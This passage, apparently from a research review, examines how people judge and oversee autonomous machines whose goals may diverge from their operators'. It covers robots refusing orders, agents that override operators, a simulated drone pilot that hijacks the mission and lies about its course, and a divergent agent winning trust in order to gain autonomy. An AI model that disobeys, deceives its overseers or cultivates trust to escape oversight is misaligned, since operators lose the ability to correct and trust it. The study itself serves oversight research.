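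In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the model to a long series of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask and, at the same time, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. She can correct the agent only if it asks. They prove that any extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot leave the human worse off if, roughly, both sides' payoffs depend on a shared quantity in a particular way and asking lowers the agent's payoff. In their main test, one language model learned when to ask and another, playing the human, learned when to oversee. The training reduced safety violations in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock.

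This design allows the underlying agent to be badly aligned, because the agent stays fixed and the designer trains only a layer that decides when to ask. The design is therefore more relevant to goal divergence than the original game. However, the assumption of compatible goals now applies to the layer, and Overman and Bayati treat their conditions as specifications for the designer to meet.

### Obedience and performance

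In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a robot that uses the orders it receives to estimate the human's preferences, then takes whatever action best fits that estimate. They define its obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the extra reward it gains over following orders. A robot can therefore have an advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

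Milli and colleagues prove that the best such robot, if it has the right model of the human, never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. The two behave identically only if the human never errs. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. Robots with more erratic humans gained more in the end but took longer because erratic orders are poor evidence of what the human wants.

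A robot may disobey when it shouldn't if its model of human preferences leaves something out. Suppose the convoy agent's model includes speed and fuel but not safety, and the leader orders it to take the valley road, which is slower and burns more fuel. The agent finds no sensible preference that would explain the order, so it concludes she has made a mistake and overrules her. In the simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than if they had followed orders. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still gained from their autonomy.

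Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order, for example its first ten. For each order, the robot infers the human's preferences from that order alone and checks whether those preferences would have led it to obey. If they often would not have, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. In simulation, this improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not reduce that of the others. The researchers advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

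In these simulations, a formula generated the orders and the human's preferences never changed. In the flood example, though, the leader's priorities shift when she takes injured people aboard. A robot that had thoroughly learned her old priorities might well treat her new orders as mistakes.

### Agents that change their goals

Goal reasoning is the study of agents that can revise their goals as well as their plans. In one version, goal-driven autonomy, the agent repeatedly compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect. If they differ, it looks for an explanation, proposes goals that fit it and decides which to pursue. For example, a convoy agent that expected a dry road and found water might infer that a dam had failed, consider warning the town or turning back, and pause the delivery.

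This works only if the agent learns that something is wrong. During a test on an underwater vehicle, low-level software lost track of the vehicle's motion. The vehicle strayed far off course, but the software did not report this to the goal-reasoning agent.

An agent called M-ARTUE chooses its goals using three general motives: achieving its operators' goals, conserving resources and options, and exploring. It scores how well each possible goal serves each motive, weights the scores by how urgent the motives currently are, and picks the goal with the highest total. The operators' goals become more urgent the longer the agent goes without achieving one, while exploration is most urgent early on. In a simulated Mars rover task, M-ARTUE performed about as well as an agent that chose goals using hand-written rules. But its design allows its goals to diverge somewhat from its operators' goals,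 because the weighting can temporarily put exploration ahead of an operator's request.

Other goal-reasoning agents try to follow their team's goals as those goals change. The Autonomous Squad Member, which controls a simulated ground vehicle, infers what its human teammates are trying to do from their actions and speech. If they stop patrolling and start to retreat, it can infer that they have seen a threat it has missed, and retreat too.

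"Rebel agents" can reject a goal or plan that someone gives them, and may explain why and suggest an alternative. An agent may refuse because it knows something its operator does not, because an order conflicts with moral rules its designers built in, or because it judges itself badly suited to the task. Designers may also want an agent that contributes dissenting views to a team or plays a stubborn character in a training exercise. Of these cases, only the moral conflict clearly involves an agent whose goals differ from its operator's, and the designers may have intended that difference.

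An agent that might refuse has reason to consider how much its operator trusts it. An inverse trust measure estimates how much others trust the agent, whereas standard computational measures estimate how much the agent should trust others. The agent judges whether trust in it is rising, falling or steady from what it can observe, chiefly its own performance. If it judges its behaviour untrustworthy, it tries to learn better behaviour. Agents have adapted this way in limited simulations, but their goals were fixed.

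Inverse trust is also poorly suited to detecting suspicion about the agent's motives. An operator who believes the agent is working for someone else may lose trust in it while its measured performance stays high. The agent would not detect this loss because its estimate mostly measures performance-based trust.

### A rescue order and a gas leak

*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) links a robot's freedom to refuse to a person's trust. In its scenario, a person and two robots search for and evacuate victims from several buildings damaged by an earthquake. One building has a gas leak that only the robots can detect. The person may order a robot to help a victim when the robot calculates that it should first stop the leak, before an explosion endangers everyone. The robot can comply, or apologise and say that it has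 to give priority to another building.

Li and Zhang define a robot's autonomy level as 1 - α, where α is the probability that it follows an order that contradicts its own reasoning. A robot with an autonomy level of 0.9 obeys one such order in ten.

To estimate trust at a distance, the robots use the timing and type of messages. A relational event model gives the rate at which one team member sends another a certain kind of message:

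rate = baseline × exp(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + ...)

Each S is a factor that may affect communication, such as how often the two were in contact before, whether the sender is human, or how much the person trusts the robot, and each θ is the weight of one factor. The system learns a particular person's weights from a practice period and the trust ratings she gives afterwards. During the mission, it holds the weights fixed and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of her trust as new messages arrive.

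Suppose her trust is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. She then sends a burst of messages asking what the robot is doing, which is three times as likely when her trust is low. The probability of low trust rises to 75%, and her expected trust falls from 0.5 to 0.3. A robot that set its autonomy level equal to her expected trust would now obey 70% of conflicting orders, up from 50%.

A gas leak is just as dangerous when the human distrusts the robot, so Li and Zhang do not want the robot simply to become more obedient. When trust is low at the start of a mission or after a violation, the robot also tries to build trust, for instance by explaining its decision or giving the estimated probability of danger.

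They tested this with 16 students in a simulated rescue. In the comparison condition, each robot kept a fixed autonomy level based on the trust the student reported after practice. Teams with adaptive robots avoided an explosion in nearly every trial, significantly more often than in the comparison condition, and the students sent fewer commands. All 16 preferred the adaptive robots, though two said people should still have a manual override.

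Unlike the others, the adaptive robots both adjusted their autonomy and tried to repair trust, so the study can't show which change helped. Explanations alone might have been enough. The leak was also real, and everyone wanted to prevent an explosion, so they disagreed because they had different information. A robot with a different goal could use the same method to win trust, then use the added autonomy to pursue that goal.

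Li and Zhang's rule also differs from the off-switch game on when a robot should act on its own. In the game, it should do so more readily when the human is likely to be wrong, whereas under their basic rule it does so more readily when she trusts it. A badly informed person may trust a robot very little, and then the two approaches lead to opposite recommendations.

### Whether refusal makes a machine unpredictable

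Teammates need to predict one another, and a machine that may refuse orders is harder to predict. The human leader must guess what information it has, how confident it is and how often it expects her to be wrong. Even if she knows that it obeys 70% of the orders it disagrees with, she does not know which ones it will refuse.

Allowing a machine to refuse orders also makes a divergent goal harder to detect. In the earlier example of two roads, two wrong choices made the leader 90% sure of divergence because a well-meaning agent would take the wrong road only 10% of the time. If a well-meaning agent had good reasons to overrule her and took that road 30% of the time, the same two choices would make her only 50% sure.

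One reply is that obedience makes a machine's actions predictable but not their results. A robot that always follows orders will walk past a gas leak that its operator doesn't know about. Designers can also restrict when an agent may depart from its instructions. Some goal-reasoning systems for teams of vehicles choose their own goals, but the software that carries them out has to satisfy a formal specification of where each behaviour is allowed and when a vehicle must switch to a safety routine. Developers can test refusals before deployment, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) proposes a benchmark for robot disobedience.

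These measures make refusals more orderly, but the leader still has to trust the agent's reasons. If the agent asks her before departing from an order, it avoids much of this problem, because she keeps the final decision and learns about the disagreement before the agent acts. Asking helps less for an underwater vehicle that has to surface to communicate, or for a robot on another planet. Such an agent may have to choose between following an outdated order and disobeying it before its operator can answer.

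## Scenario studies and surveys: how people judge a machine's intentions

When a machine refuses an order, the person leading it has to judge its reasons. Researchers can study such judgements without building a machine. In a scenario study, participants read about a machine or watch it on video, then rate how much they trust it. Each participant usually sees one version of the scenario. If two versions differ only in a sentence about the machine's purpose, and researchers assign participants to them at random, any difference in average ratings comes from that sentence or from chance.

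Intention is harder to isolate with a working machine than in a written scenario. A convoy agent that overvalues speed also picks different roads, so a leader who comes to distrust it may be reacting to the roads or to the agent's motive for choosing them. In a scenario, researchers can change the motive and keep the roads the same. They can also afford to show the scenario to several hundred people online.

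The main drawback of scenario studies is that participants have nothing at stake, because they only read about the mountain road and don't have to drive over it. The story also tells them what the machine intends, which a real leader would have to work out for herself.

Researchers can vary several features at once in written stories. Lyons and colleagues describe a study in which participants read accounts of technology that scored high or low on the six features of their "teammate-likeness" model. Interdependence, rich communication and a focus on the team were each uniquely related to how committed readers felt to the technology. Benevolence was not, although it might overlap too much with the other features for its separate contribution to be visible. *Examining the Role of AI Information-Sharing on Trust in Human-AI Teams* (2025) uses a factorial survey, which systematically varies the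 details of a description, to study how people react to the ways an AI teammate shares information.

Designers use the method too. Stars and Stripes reported that the US Air Force's research laboratory, which then hoped to field its Skyborg combat drone by 2023, planned to show focus groups videos of AI acting independently and in unexpected ways. The laboratory intended to use the groups' feedback in designing future systems.

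### A security robot that states its intentions

Joseph Lyons, a scientist at that laboratory, and his colleagues have repeatedly used videos of a robot that guards the entrance to a secure area and carries a non-lethal device for stopping intruders. *Trusting Robocop*, a 2019 paper from this work, describes the scene. The robot asks each visitor for identification, checks it and announces the result with a male voice, on-screen text and arm movements. It lets two men through but refuses the third, who looks confused and walks towards it. The robot gives him a final warning, and he comes closer to try his badge again. The robot then uses the device on him, and it is not obvious which of them is at fault.

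In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Lyons and his colleagues varied the robot's reliability and what they told participants about its social intent, meaning how its programming weighs its own interests against those of the people around it. Two levels of reliability and four statements of intent made eight conditions, and each of the 320 participants saw only one. Participants rated their trust in the robot (their willingness to be vulnerable to it) and its trustworthiness (beliefs about qualities such as its benevolence). They also said where they would favour using such a robot.

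Reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness, but the only reported effect of stated intent was on perceived trustworthiness. Lyons and colleagues report in their review that participants rated a robot with a self-sacrificing intent higher on benevolence and integrity than robots with other intents. Participants were more favourable to using the robot in military settings than in public ones.

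These results do not show that good intentions made up for poor reliability, because an effect of intent alone is not enough evidence of that. Some invented ratings on a seven-point scale illustrate why.

| | Neutral intent | Self-sacrificing intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable robot** | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| **Unreliable robot** | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The better intent raises the rating by half a point in both rows, but unreliability lowers it by two points, so good intent recovers only a quarter of the loss. To show that good intent fully compensates for unreliability, researchers would have to compare the unreliable, self-sacrificing robot with the reliable, neutral one and find no meaningful difference. If the 320 participants were spread evenly, that comparison would have 40 people on each side. Groups of that size give a study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations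 (a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person), and it could easily miss a smaller one. The test of reliability's overall effect compares 160 people with 160, which gives the same chance of detecting a difference half as large.

It makes some sense that trust, more strictly defined, depended on reliability, while intent affected judgements of character. A visitor who believes the robot would rather be damaged than hurt him may still not want to stand in front of it if it misreads badges.

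*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* concludes that information about a robot's intent-based programming might increase public acceptance of robots authorised to use force. This information would be useful if it were true, but participants knew the robot's intent only from the researchers' description, and a manufacturer could write the same description for a robot with any objective. If people believe a description of a machine's good intentions, their trust can rise without any change in what the machine does, which makes their trust less well calibrated.

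### Intent and the authority to act on it

A robot's intent should matter less if the robot cannot act on it. Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024; first published online in January 2022) tested this in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* by varying the robot's decision authority and whether its stated intent was benevolent or self-protective. They recruited 340 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and measured trust, perceived trustworthiness and desire to use the robot.

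Participants trusted the robot more when its stated intent was benevolent than when it was self-protective. There were also several statistical interactions, in which the effect of intent depended on how much authority the robot had. Lyons, Jessup and Vo interpret these as evidence that intent may matter most when the robot has discretion over carrying it out. As in the earlier study, participants preferred military use of the robot.

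This time, intent affected trust itself, possibly because the study compared two opposed intents, while the earlier one divided its participants among four. A robot that puts its own protection first is also an unusually clear case of a machine whose priorities conflict with a visitor's. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies differ in other ways too.

The interactions fit the idea that people need to guess a machine's goal when it chooses among actions. If a human operator decides whether the robot fires, a participant can reasonably consider the operator's intentions and ignore the robot's. But a machine without the final say can still influence the decision. The convoy agent might be unable to choose the road but still emphasise the mountain road's advantages because its objective favours speed. People who pay less attention to a machine's intent whenever a human has formal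 authority would miss this influence.

Trust may also vary with the viewer's characteristics. To study this, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, showed 316 people a two-minute video of a security robot. Two later papers consider how the robot uses its authority. *Rewarding Trust* (2025) examines whether a security robot's ability to offer rewards affects public acceptance, and *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) is about how fairly the robot treats people.

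All the security-robot videos put the viewer in the position of a bystander, who does not depend on the robot to finish a task and so is not its teammate. A teammate would want to know more than the robot's intent towards visitors. A guard working beside the robot would also care whether it would cover for him or report his mistakes to their employer.

### Explaining disobedience and explaining a lie

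Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps for a machine to explain itself after doing something its partner did not want. In their online experiment with 156 participants, reported in *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain*, an explanation raised trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed a human's order but lowered trust in one that had lied.

Disobedience alone doesn't show an agent's motive, so a good reason can help a lot. Suppose the convoy agent turns back from the valley against orders, and the leader thinks it is equally likely to be on her side and know something she does not, or to be pursuing another goal. It then tells her that the river is rising, and she can see that it is. If an agent on her side would have such a checkable reason 80% of the time, and an agent pursuing another goal only 20% of the time, the chance that it is on her side rises from 50% to 80%.

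People may also be ready to accept a machine's refusal in principle. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey on autonomous weapons in which a majority thought robots should be able to refuse orders that violate some rules of engagement. An explanation can then show that a particular refusal was of this kind.

A lie is different because explaining it can rule out the most innocent interpretation. Suppose the agent instead tells the leader that the valley road is closed, and she finds it open. She might put the chance of an honest mistake, such as an old map, at 60% and the chance of deception at 40%. If the agent then explains that it said this to keep her from choosing the slower road, she can rule out a mistake. Her trust would fall even if she thought the agent's reason was decent.

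That account works less well if the participants already knew from the story that the AI had lied. The explanation might then have hurt because it came from the same source as the lie. A leader who has caught the agent lying to steer her choice has grounds to treat its explanation as another attempt to do so. Some participants may instead have thought that a teammate should never lie, and taken the explanation as a failure to admit that the lie was wrong. An experiment could separate these possibilities by presenting the reason in an independent log. This should do less damage than the agent's own account if people object to the source, but about the same damage if they object to lying itself.

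The experiment measured trust, and a lying teammate may deserve less of it, so the results do not show that machines should explain refusals and keep quiet about lies. A divergent agent could also exploit the more favourable result by giving a good reason each time it disobeys. In the river example, the explanation was informative because the leader could check it and a divergent agent would seldom have one. She would learn little from the explanation if the agent could produce a plausible reason for anything.

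Another scenario study found that the kind of wrongdoing mattered less. In the first part of *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, participants read about an AI teammate whose recommendations either followed or violated a set of ethical principles. Violations affected both participants' trust in the teammate and their judgement of how ethical it was. Which principle it violated affected only the ethical judgement.

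### Pilots who see themselves as parents

People who might work with such machines describe a more conditional trust. Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers had prepared topics but could follow up on what each pilot raised. They then grouped the answers into themes.

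The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, so they might still trust it after an unethical act. Once they felt it had matured, they would probably lose trust in it over the same act. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision and see that it was improving or planned to improve.

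However, the pilots also doubted that they could understand a machine's processing. Lopez and colleagues describe two views of the machine, as a childlike teammate that cannot bear moral responsibility and as an advanced one whose decisions may be too complex to understand. If a childlike machine violates trust, little repair may be needed, but once the machine has matured and repair becomes necessary, the pilots may be unable to follow the explanation they want.

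Patience with an immature machine is sensible if its mistakes come from inexperience, because experience will correct them. But patience also makes goal divergence harder to notice. A pilot who expects a new teammate to go wrong often will learn little from each deviation, just as the convoy leader learned less about an agent that often had good reasons to overrule her. An agent with the wrong objective may also get better at pursuing it as it learns, and the pilot might take its steadier flying and quicker decisions as the improvement he was hoping for.

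Fourteen interviews cannot show how common these views are among pilots. The pilots were also discussing largely hypothetical teammates, so their predictions about what they would forgive may not hold after a bad flight. The interviews are more useful for showing that the same act can mean different things at different stages of a working relationship, which a single rating after a two-minute video is likely to miss.

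### What people say and what they do

All this evidence consists of what people say, which can be only loosely connected to what they do, as a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory shows. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. Each flew four simulated trials of about five minutes, monitoring systems, communicating, tracking a target and managing resources at the same time.

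Automation was available for every job. An aviator could switch it on unprompted, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation, or in response to a prompt that appeared when performance dropped, which they call compliance. Reliance was the share of time the automation was on. The automation was about 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% in the others. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general propensity to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in a 12-item checklist on their trust in this automation.

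Participants with a higher general propensity to trust also gave the automation higher trust ratings. But neither measure came close to a statistically significant relation with delegation, compliance or reliance. The automation's reliability had no detectable effect on how much they used it either.

The type of task made much more difference. The aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a heavier workload. The automation tended to stay on longer when they turned it on unprompted than when they did so in response to a prompt.

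The study had only 17 participants, so its failure to detect a relation between trust and use of the automation is weak evidence that none exists. A simple correlation between one trust score per person and time spent using the automation would have to be stronger than about 0.48 to reach significance, so the study would probably miss a moderate influence of trust. Ranes and colleagues also point out that the two levels of reliability were close together, and the aviators may have considered both good enough.

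The National Academies committee judged that analyses since 2004 have consistently found that trust affects whether people rely on technology or comply with it. One small experiment does not overturn that, but Lyons and colleagues mention another case in which trust did not predict compliance. When participants saw why a route planner proposed redirecting an unmanned aircraft, they complied twice as often, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Because they could see the reason, they may have judged the proposal itself and relied less on their opinion of the planner.

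There is also a simple reason why trust and use can part even when people act sensibly. Suppose the convoy leader can let the agent plan the route or plan it herself. The agent's plan is worth 10 to her if it serves her goal and 2 if it does not, and her own plan is worth 5. If p is the probability that the agent serves her goal, she should use it when

10p + 2(1 - p) > 5

or when p is above 0.375. Her trust can fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without changing her decision, although a questionnaire would register a collapse. A further drop to 0.35 would barely show on the questionnaire but would make her plan the route herself. If she is so busy that her own plan would be worth only 3, the threshold falls to 0.125, which would explain why workload predicted the aviators' compliance when trust did not.

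The threshold also depends on how much harm a divergent agent can do. If its plan would be worth -20 when it does not serve her goal, she should use it only when p is above about 0.83. Near that level, small differences in trust would change her behaviour. The Army simulation had no comparable danger, so the weak link between trust and use observed there might not hold on a mission where the machine could get someone killed. A scenario study has no payoffs for the participant, so it cannot show where this threshold lies.

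### Ratings when the goals diverge

The scenario studies give reasonable evidence that people care about a machine's intentions when they are told what those intentions are. They cannot show whether people would notice a divergent goal unaided. Participants read that a robot protects itself first, which the convoy leader learned only after several bad trips.

People who give a machine a low trust rating might still use it, because its work may be useful even when it serves someone else's goal. High ratings are also limited as evidence of behavior, because participants who say they would trust a benevolent robot have not had to decide how closely to watch it.

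Behavioural measures alone do not solve the problem. The aviators performed better the more they used the automation, by about one point on the task score for every 10% increase in use, but they did not report a lighter workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that they kept monitoring it. A log of when the automation was on would record them as relying on it, but not how much they checked it or whether they were looking for faults or for evidence of a different goal. To find out, a researcher would have to record which information people look at and when they intervene, and ask them what they think the machine is trying to do.

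## Simulated missions with a machine teammate

In a simulated mission, people depend on a machine to finish a task, often for hours. Researchers can record every message people send the machine, how quickly they react when it goes wrong and how well the team performs, which captures more than ratings or a log of when the automation was on. They can also make the machine work against its team without endangering anyone. A group at Arizona State University did this in the aircraft task with a navigator, a pilot and a photographer.

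### The aircraft testbed

The Arizona State simulator imitates the ground control station of the US Air Force's Predator drone. The three team members communicate only by text chat, and each has information that the others need. According to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), at each target the navigator first provides information, the pilot and the photographer then negotiate, and finally the photographer reports whether the picture is good.

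A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has about a dozen targets. The team starts with 1,000 points and loses some for missing targets, taking good photographs too slowly and spending time in warning or alarm states. Each target also has an efficiency score, which starts at 1,000 and drops by one point for every second spent there and by 200 if the photograph is bad or missing. A team that spends 90 seconds at a target scores 910 with a good photograph and 710 without one. Neither score depends on why a photograph was late, so a pilot with a faulty altitude sensor could lose the team the same number of points as a pilot that was saving fuel.

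Two earlier experiments in the simulator showed how much the pilot affects the rest of the team. In the first, the pilot was always an ordinary participant, but the researchers told half of the 20 teams that it was software. Those teams liked the pilot more, gave it more suggestions and reported a lighter workload, but planned less and were less efficient at the targets.

The second experiment included a working software pilot, built on a computer model of human thinking called ACT-R. Ten teams flew with it, ten with an untrained human pilot and ten with an experimenter who asked for the right information at the right time. The experimenter's teams did best. Teams with the software matched those with an untrained pilot on the overall mission score but processed targets less efficiently. The software could identify its own information needs but not its teammates', so it mostly asked for information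 and seldom volunteered any. Its human teammates seem to have become less forthcoming too. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* calls this entrainment, meaning that one member's way of communicating gradually changes everyone else's.

### Eighteen faults and a hijacking

The third experiment was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a trained experimenter played the pilot with a vocabulary as limited as the software's. The navigator and photographer had sheets of phrases that the pilot could understand. Each team flew ten missions in two sessions of about seven hours, one or two weeks apart. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* reports 20 teams and 40 participants. Other papers on the experiment report 22 teams and 44 participants. One of these is *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019), which gives the success rates.

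In *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019), the teams' first mission had no faults. Every later mission had one display failure and one agent failure, and the last also had a hijacking.

| Trouble | What happened | What the team had to do | Times per team | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Display failure** | The pilot's or photographer's screen lost information about the aircraft | Get the information to that person from a teammate | 9 | 65% |
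| **Agent failure** | The pilot misunderstood details of a target, or flew on before the photographer had a picture | Keep sending the correct details, or direct the pilot back | 9 | 64% |
| **Hijacking** | The pilot flew towards an enemy site and claimed to be going elsewhere | Alert intelligence, a role played by another experimenter, by chat | 1 | 41% |

Although the overall rates for the first two kinds of trouble were nearly equal, teams overcame more and more of the display failures over the ten missions and fewer and fewer of the agent failures. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams Operating Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019) used the timing of messages to measure how long teams took to devise and carry out a response to each failure. They found teams more resilient to display failures and suggest three reasons: display failures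 are more explicit, odd behaviour by the agent takes longer to recognise as a failure, and people may have trusted the agent too much and themselves too little, and so let the failure continue.

The third reason would be the most worrying for goal divergence, because people who defer to a confused agent would presumably also defer to one with its own agenda. But the decline may instead be due to the schedule, which did not spread the different types of agent failure evenly across missions. The pilot partly misunderstood a target in two of the last three missions, but in only one of the seven before. If a partial misunderstanding is harder to spot than a complete one, teams would have appeared to get worse even if their skill had not changed.

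### Why most teams missed the hijacking

Only nine of the 22 teams (41%) succeeded in raising the alarm, even though the experimenters had pointed out the enemy site to the navigators during training and told them to contact intelligence if the aircraft headed there. The teams did not have to work out why the pilot was going there. A navigator who thought the pilot was lost would have counted as successful after sending the same message as one who suspected sabotage. The 41% therefore measures how often people noticed where the aircraft was going, not how often they realised that the pilot had turned against them.

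By then, each team had also dealt with up to nine agent failures, all of them ordinary faults. The usual remedy was to repeat the instruction or send the pilot back to the target, so when the pilot flew the wrong course, the teams must have thought it had misunderstood again. But repeating the waypoint does not help if the pilot understood it the first time, just as clearer radio messages would not have stopped the truck that kept driving past. The teams had good reason to expect another fault, and a real crew would have even more after years of mostly ordinary faults.

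Many other explanations are possible. The hijacking occurred once per team, in the final mission, which *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* describes as the most demanding of the ten. Lematta places it in the last 20 minutes of that mission and McNeese and colleagues in the last 10, so it came near the end of a long second day. Tired people with too many targets to photograph might have missed any change of course. The pilot also flew to the wrong place and gave false information about it at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

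No comparison condition separates these explanations. One comparison would be a navigation fault that the pilot did not deny and that took the aircraft to the same site at the same point in mission 10. If teams caught that fault much more often, the pilot's denial would be the likely reason they missed the hijacking. Another would be a hijacking in mission 5, when the workload was lighter. A third would use a pilot everyone knew was human, since people might be quicker or slower to suspect a person than a machine.

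There were also few hijacking trials, because each team met the hijacking only once, compared with nine times for display and agent failures. Teams succeeded in nine of 22 attempts, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 61%. The top of that range is close to the rate for agent failures. A hijacking may well be harder to catch than a fault, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much harder.

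### How the better teams communicated

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* describes two teams from mission 10. In the better team, all three members sent more messages whenever something went wrong, and the team overcame every problem, including the hijacking. In the other, the members communicated more during the display failure and solved it. But the navigator then sent no messages during the agent failure, and the photographer either did not anticipate what teammates needed during the hijacking or was unaware of it.

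The paper also measures how often a team's pattern of messages repeats, from 0% (never) to 100% (perfect repetition). It concludes that more flexible teams overcame more failures. However, there were only two teams, and their scores differed little (48% and 54%).

Lematta counted the messages that were new for the team in content, sender or recipient, leaving out routine exchanges about targets. Among 19 teams grouped by performance, the best group averaged about 46 such messages per mission, the middle group 22 and the lowest group 36. Only the difference between the best and middle groups was statistically significant, and by a fairly lenient standard. Because the lowest group averaged more than the middle group, it is hard to argue that novel messages simply improve performance. A struggling team may also try new messages because the old ones are not working.

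Novel messages were less common in the second session, at 26 to 32 per mission, until mission 10, when they rose to about 45. Some of the increase may have come from teams discussing the hijacked pilot's course, which would mean that some teams noticed something odd but didn't report it. The extra workload and the additional failure could also have produced more messages.

The two human members need to talk to each other to check what the pilot tells them. The navigator knows the route and the photographer knows which pictures are still missing, so together they can compare the pilot's account with information it does not control. Entrainment could interfere with this, because if a pilot that rarely volunteers information makes its teammates less talkative, they will have fewer chances to discover that it is lying.

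### Trust in strong and weak teams

McNeese and colleagues examined whether trust in the pilot was related to team performance. They sorted 20 of the teams into low, medium and high performers, based on their scores and the number of failures they overcame. The navigator and photographer answered 25 questions, adapted from Mayer and colleagues' work on trust in organisations, after mission 4 and again after mission 10.

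They report that low-performing teams trusted the agent less than medium- and high-performing teams did, but the evidence is thin. Performance group had no significant overall effect on the answers, and the claim depends on one question, which asked whether the person would tell the pilot about their own mistakes even if they could not monitor it. On a five-point scale, low performers averaged 3.31, medium performers 4.35 and high performers 3.79, and only the low and medium performers differed significantly. With 25 questions and three groups to compare, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

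Even a solid difference would not show whether distrust caused poor performance or resulted from it, as McNeese and colleagues acknowledge. A team that keeps missing photographs might blame the pilot.

Trust in the agent fell from 4.09 to 3.54 between the two surveys. McNeese and colleagues suggest that people formed a poor opinion of the agent in the first session and carried it into the second. But the second survey also came shortly after the agent had flown towards enemy territory and lied about it. A team that noticed this should have trusted the agent less, in which case the lower trust would be well calibrated. A useful follow-up would compare the nine teams that raised the alarm with the 13 that did not. If trust fell equally in both groups, the hijacking was probably not the cause.

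Participants also rated how far they would give a teammate the benefit of the doubt if someone questioned that teammate's motives, a question that studies of machine reliability rarely include. The average was 3.76 for the human teammate and 3.21 for the agent. Participants also wished more strongly for a way to monitor the agent. They therefore began with a less charitable view of the machine's motives than of the other person's. More than half of the teams still failed to report the agent when it turned on them, so general suspicion is evidently not enough for people to know when to act.

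### An AI teammate that behaves unethically

Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues manipulated a machine's conduct more systematically in *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (2023). Their teams had two people and one AI teammate, again played by a hidden person. In three missions, the AI did something either ethical or unethical, and participants rated their trust in both teammates after each mission.

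Unethical acts affected nearly all of the trust measures, which included confidence in the AI, fear of it and the wish to monitor it. By mission 3, however, trust in the AI had returned to its mission 1 level. This may not mean that participants forgave the unethical AI, because they gave their mission 1 ratings after that mission, when it had already misbehaved once. Their trust may not have returned to the level they would have had in a well-behaved teammate. They may also have grown used to the AI's behaviour.

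Trust in either teammate had no significant relation to individual performance. Schelble and colleagues note that this differs from earlier research on human-AI teams in which the AI violated trust through incompetence. The difference may arise because a teammate that flies badly makes everyone's job harder, whereas one that does its job well by objectionable means may leave a participant's own work unaffected. If so, individual scores would be a poor way to tell whether participants had noticed a problem with the AI's values.

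An unethical act does not show that the AI has a different goal from its human teammates. A convoy agent might commandeer a farmer's truck because it shares the leader's goal of reaching a flooded town. The leader could object to this and still be confident that they had the same goal.

### A pilot that can reject the crew's route

Most of the agents described so far did wrong by accident or because they were scripted to. *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024), a study at the Georgia Institute of Technology, varied how much say the machine had. Each of the 27 participants sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and played an analyst looking for enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels off San Diego. A real software pilot flew the aircraft. The analyst had to get close enough to classify the ships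 while staying out of range of the enemy's weapons.

All participants flew with four versions of the pilot, under both light and heavy workloads. The basic version followed a search pattern and went wherever the analyst told it. The second did the same but offered improvements to the pattern on request. The third, a "collaborative" version, could accept or reject the analyst's waypoints without explanation. The fourth steered around enemy weapon ranges by itself and otherwise followed the analyst's route.

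Participants disliked the collaborative pilot, mainly because it did not explain its decisions. The threat-avoiding pilot was the clear favourite. They said they liked keeping full authority over navigation while getting help with the threats, which freed them to plan further ahead.

Both pilots sometimes departed from the analyst's instructions. The preferred pilot combined her waypoints with its own avoidance of enemy ships, so it might fly around a ship when she had asked for a straight line. But she could see the ship, and she also wanted to avoid getting shot. When the collaborative pilot rejected a waypoint, she could see no purpose in it, so she could not tell whether it had found a better route or had different priorities. It also left her responsible for avoiding enemy weapons with only partial authority over where to fly. People may have resented that arrangement as much as the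 lack of an explanation. To find out, the researchers would need to test a version that could reject waypoints and explain why.

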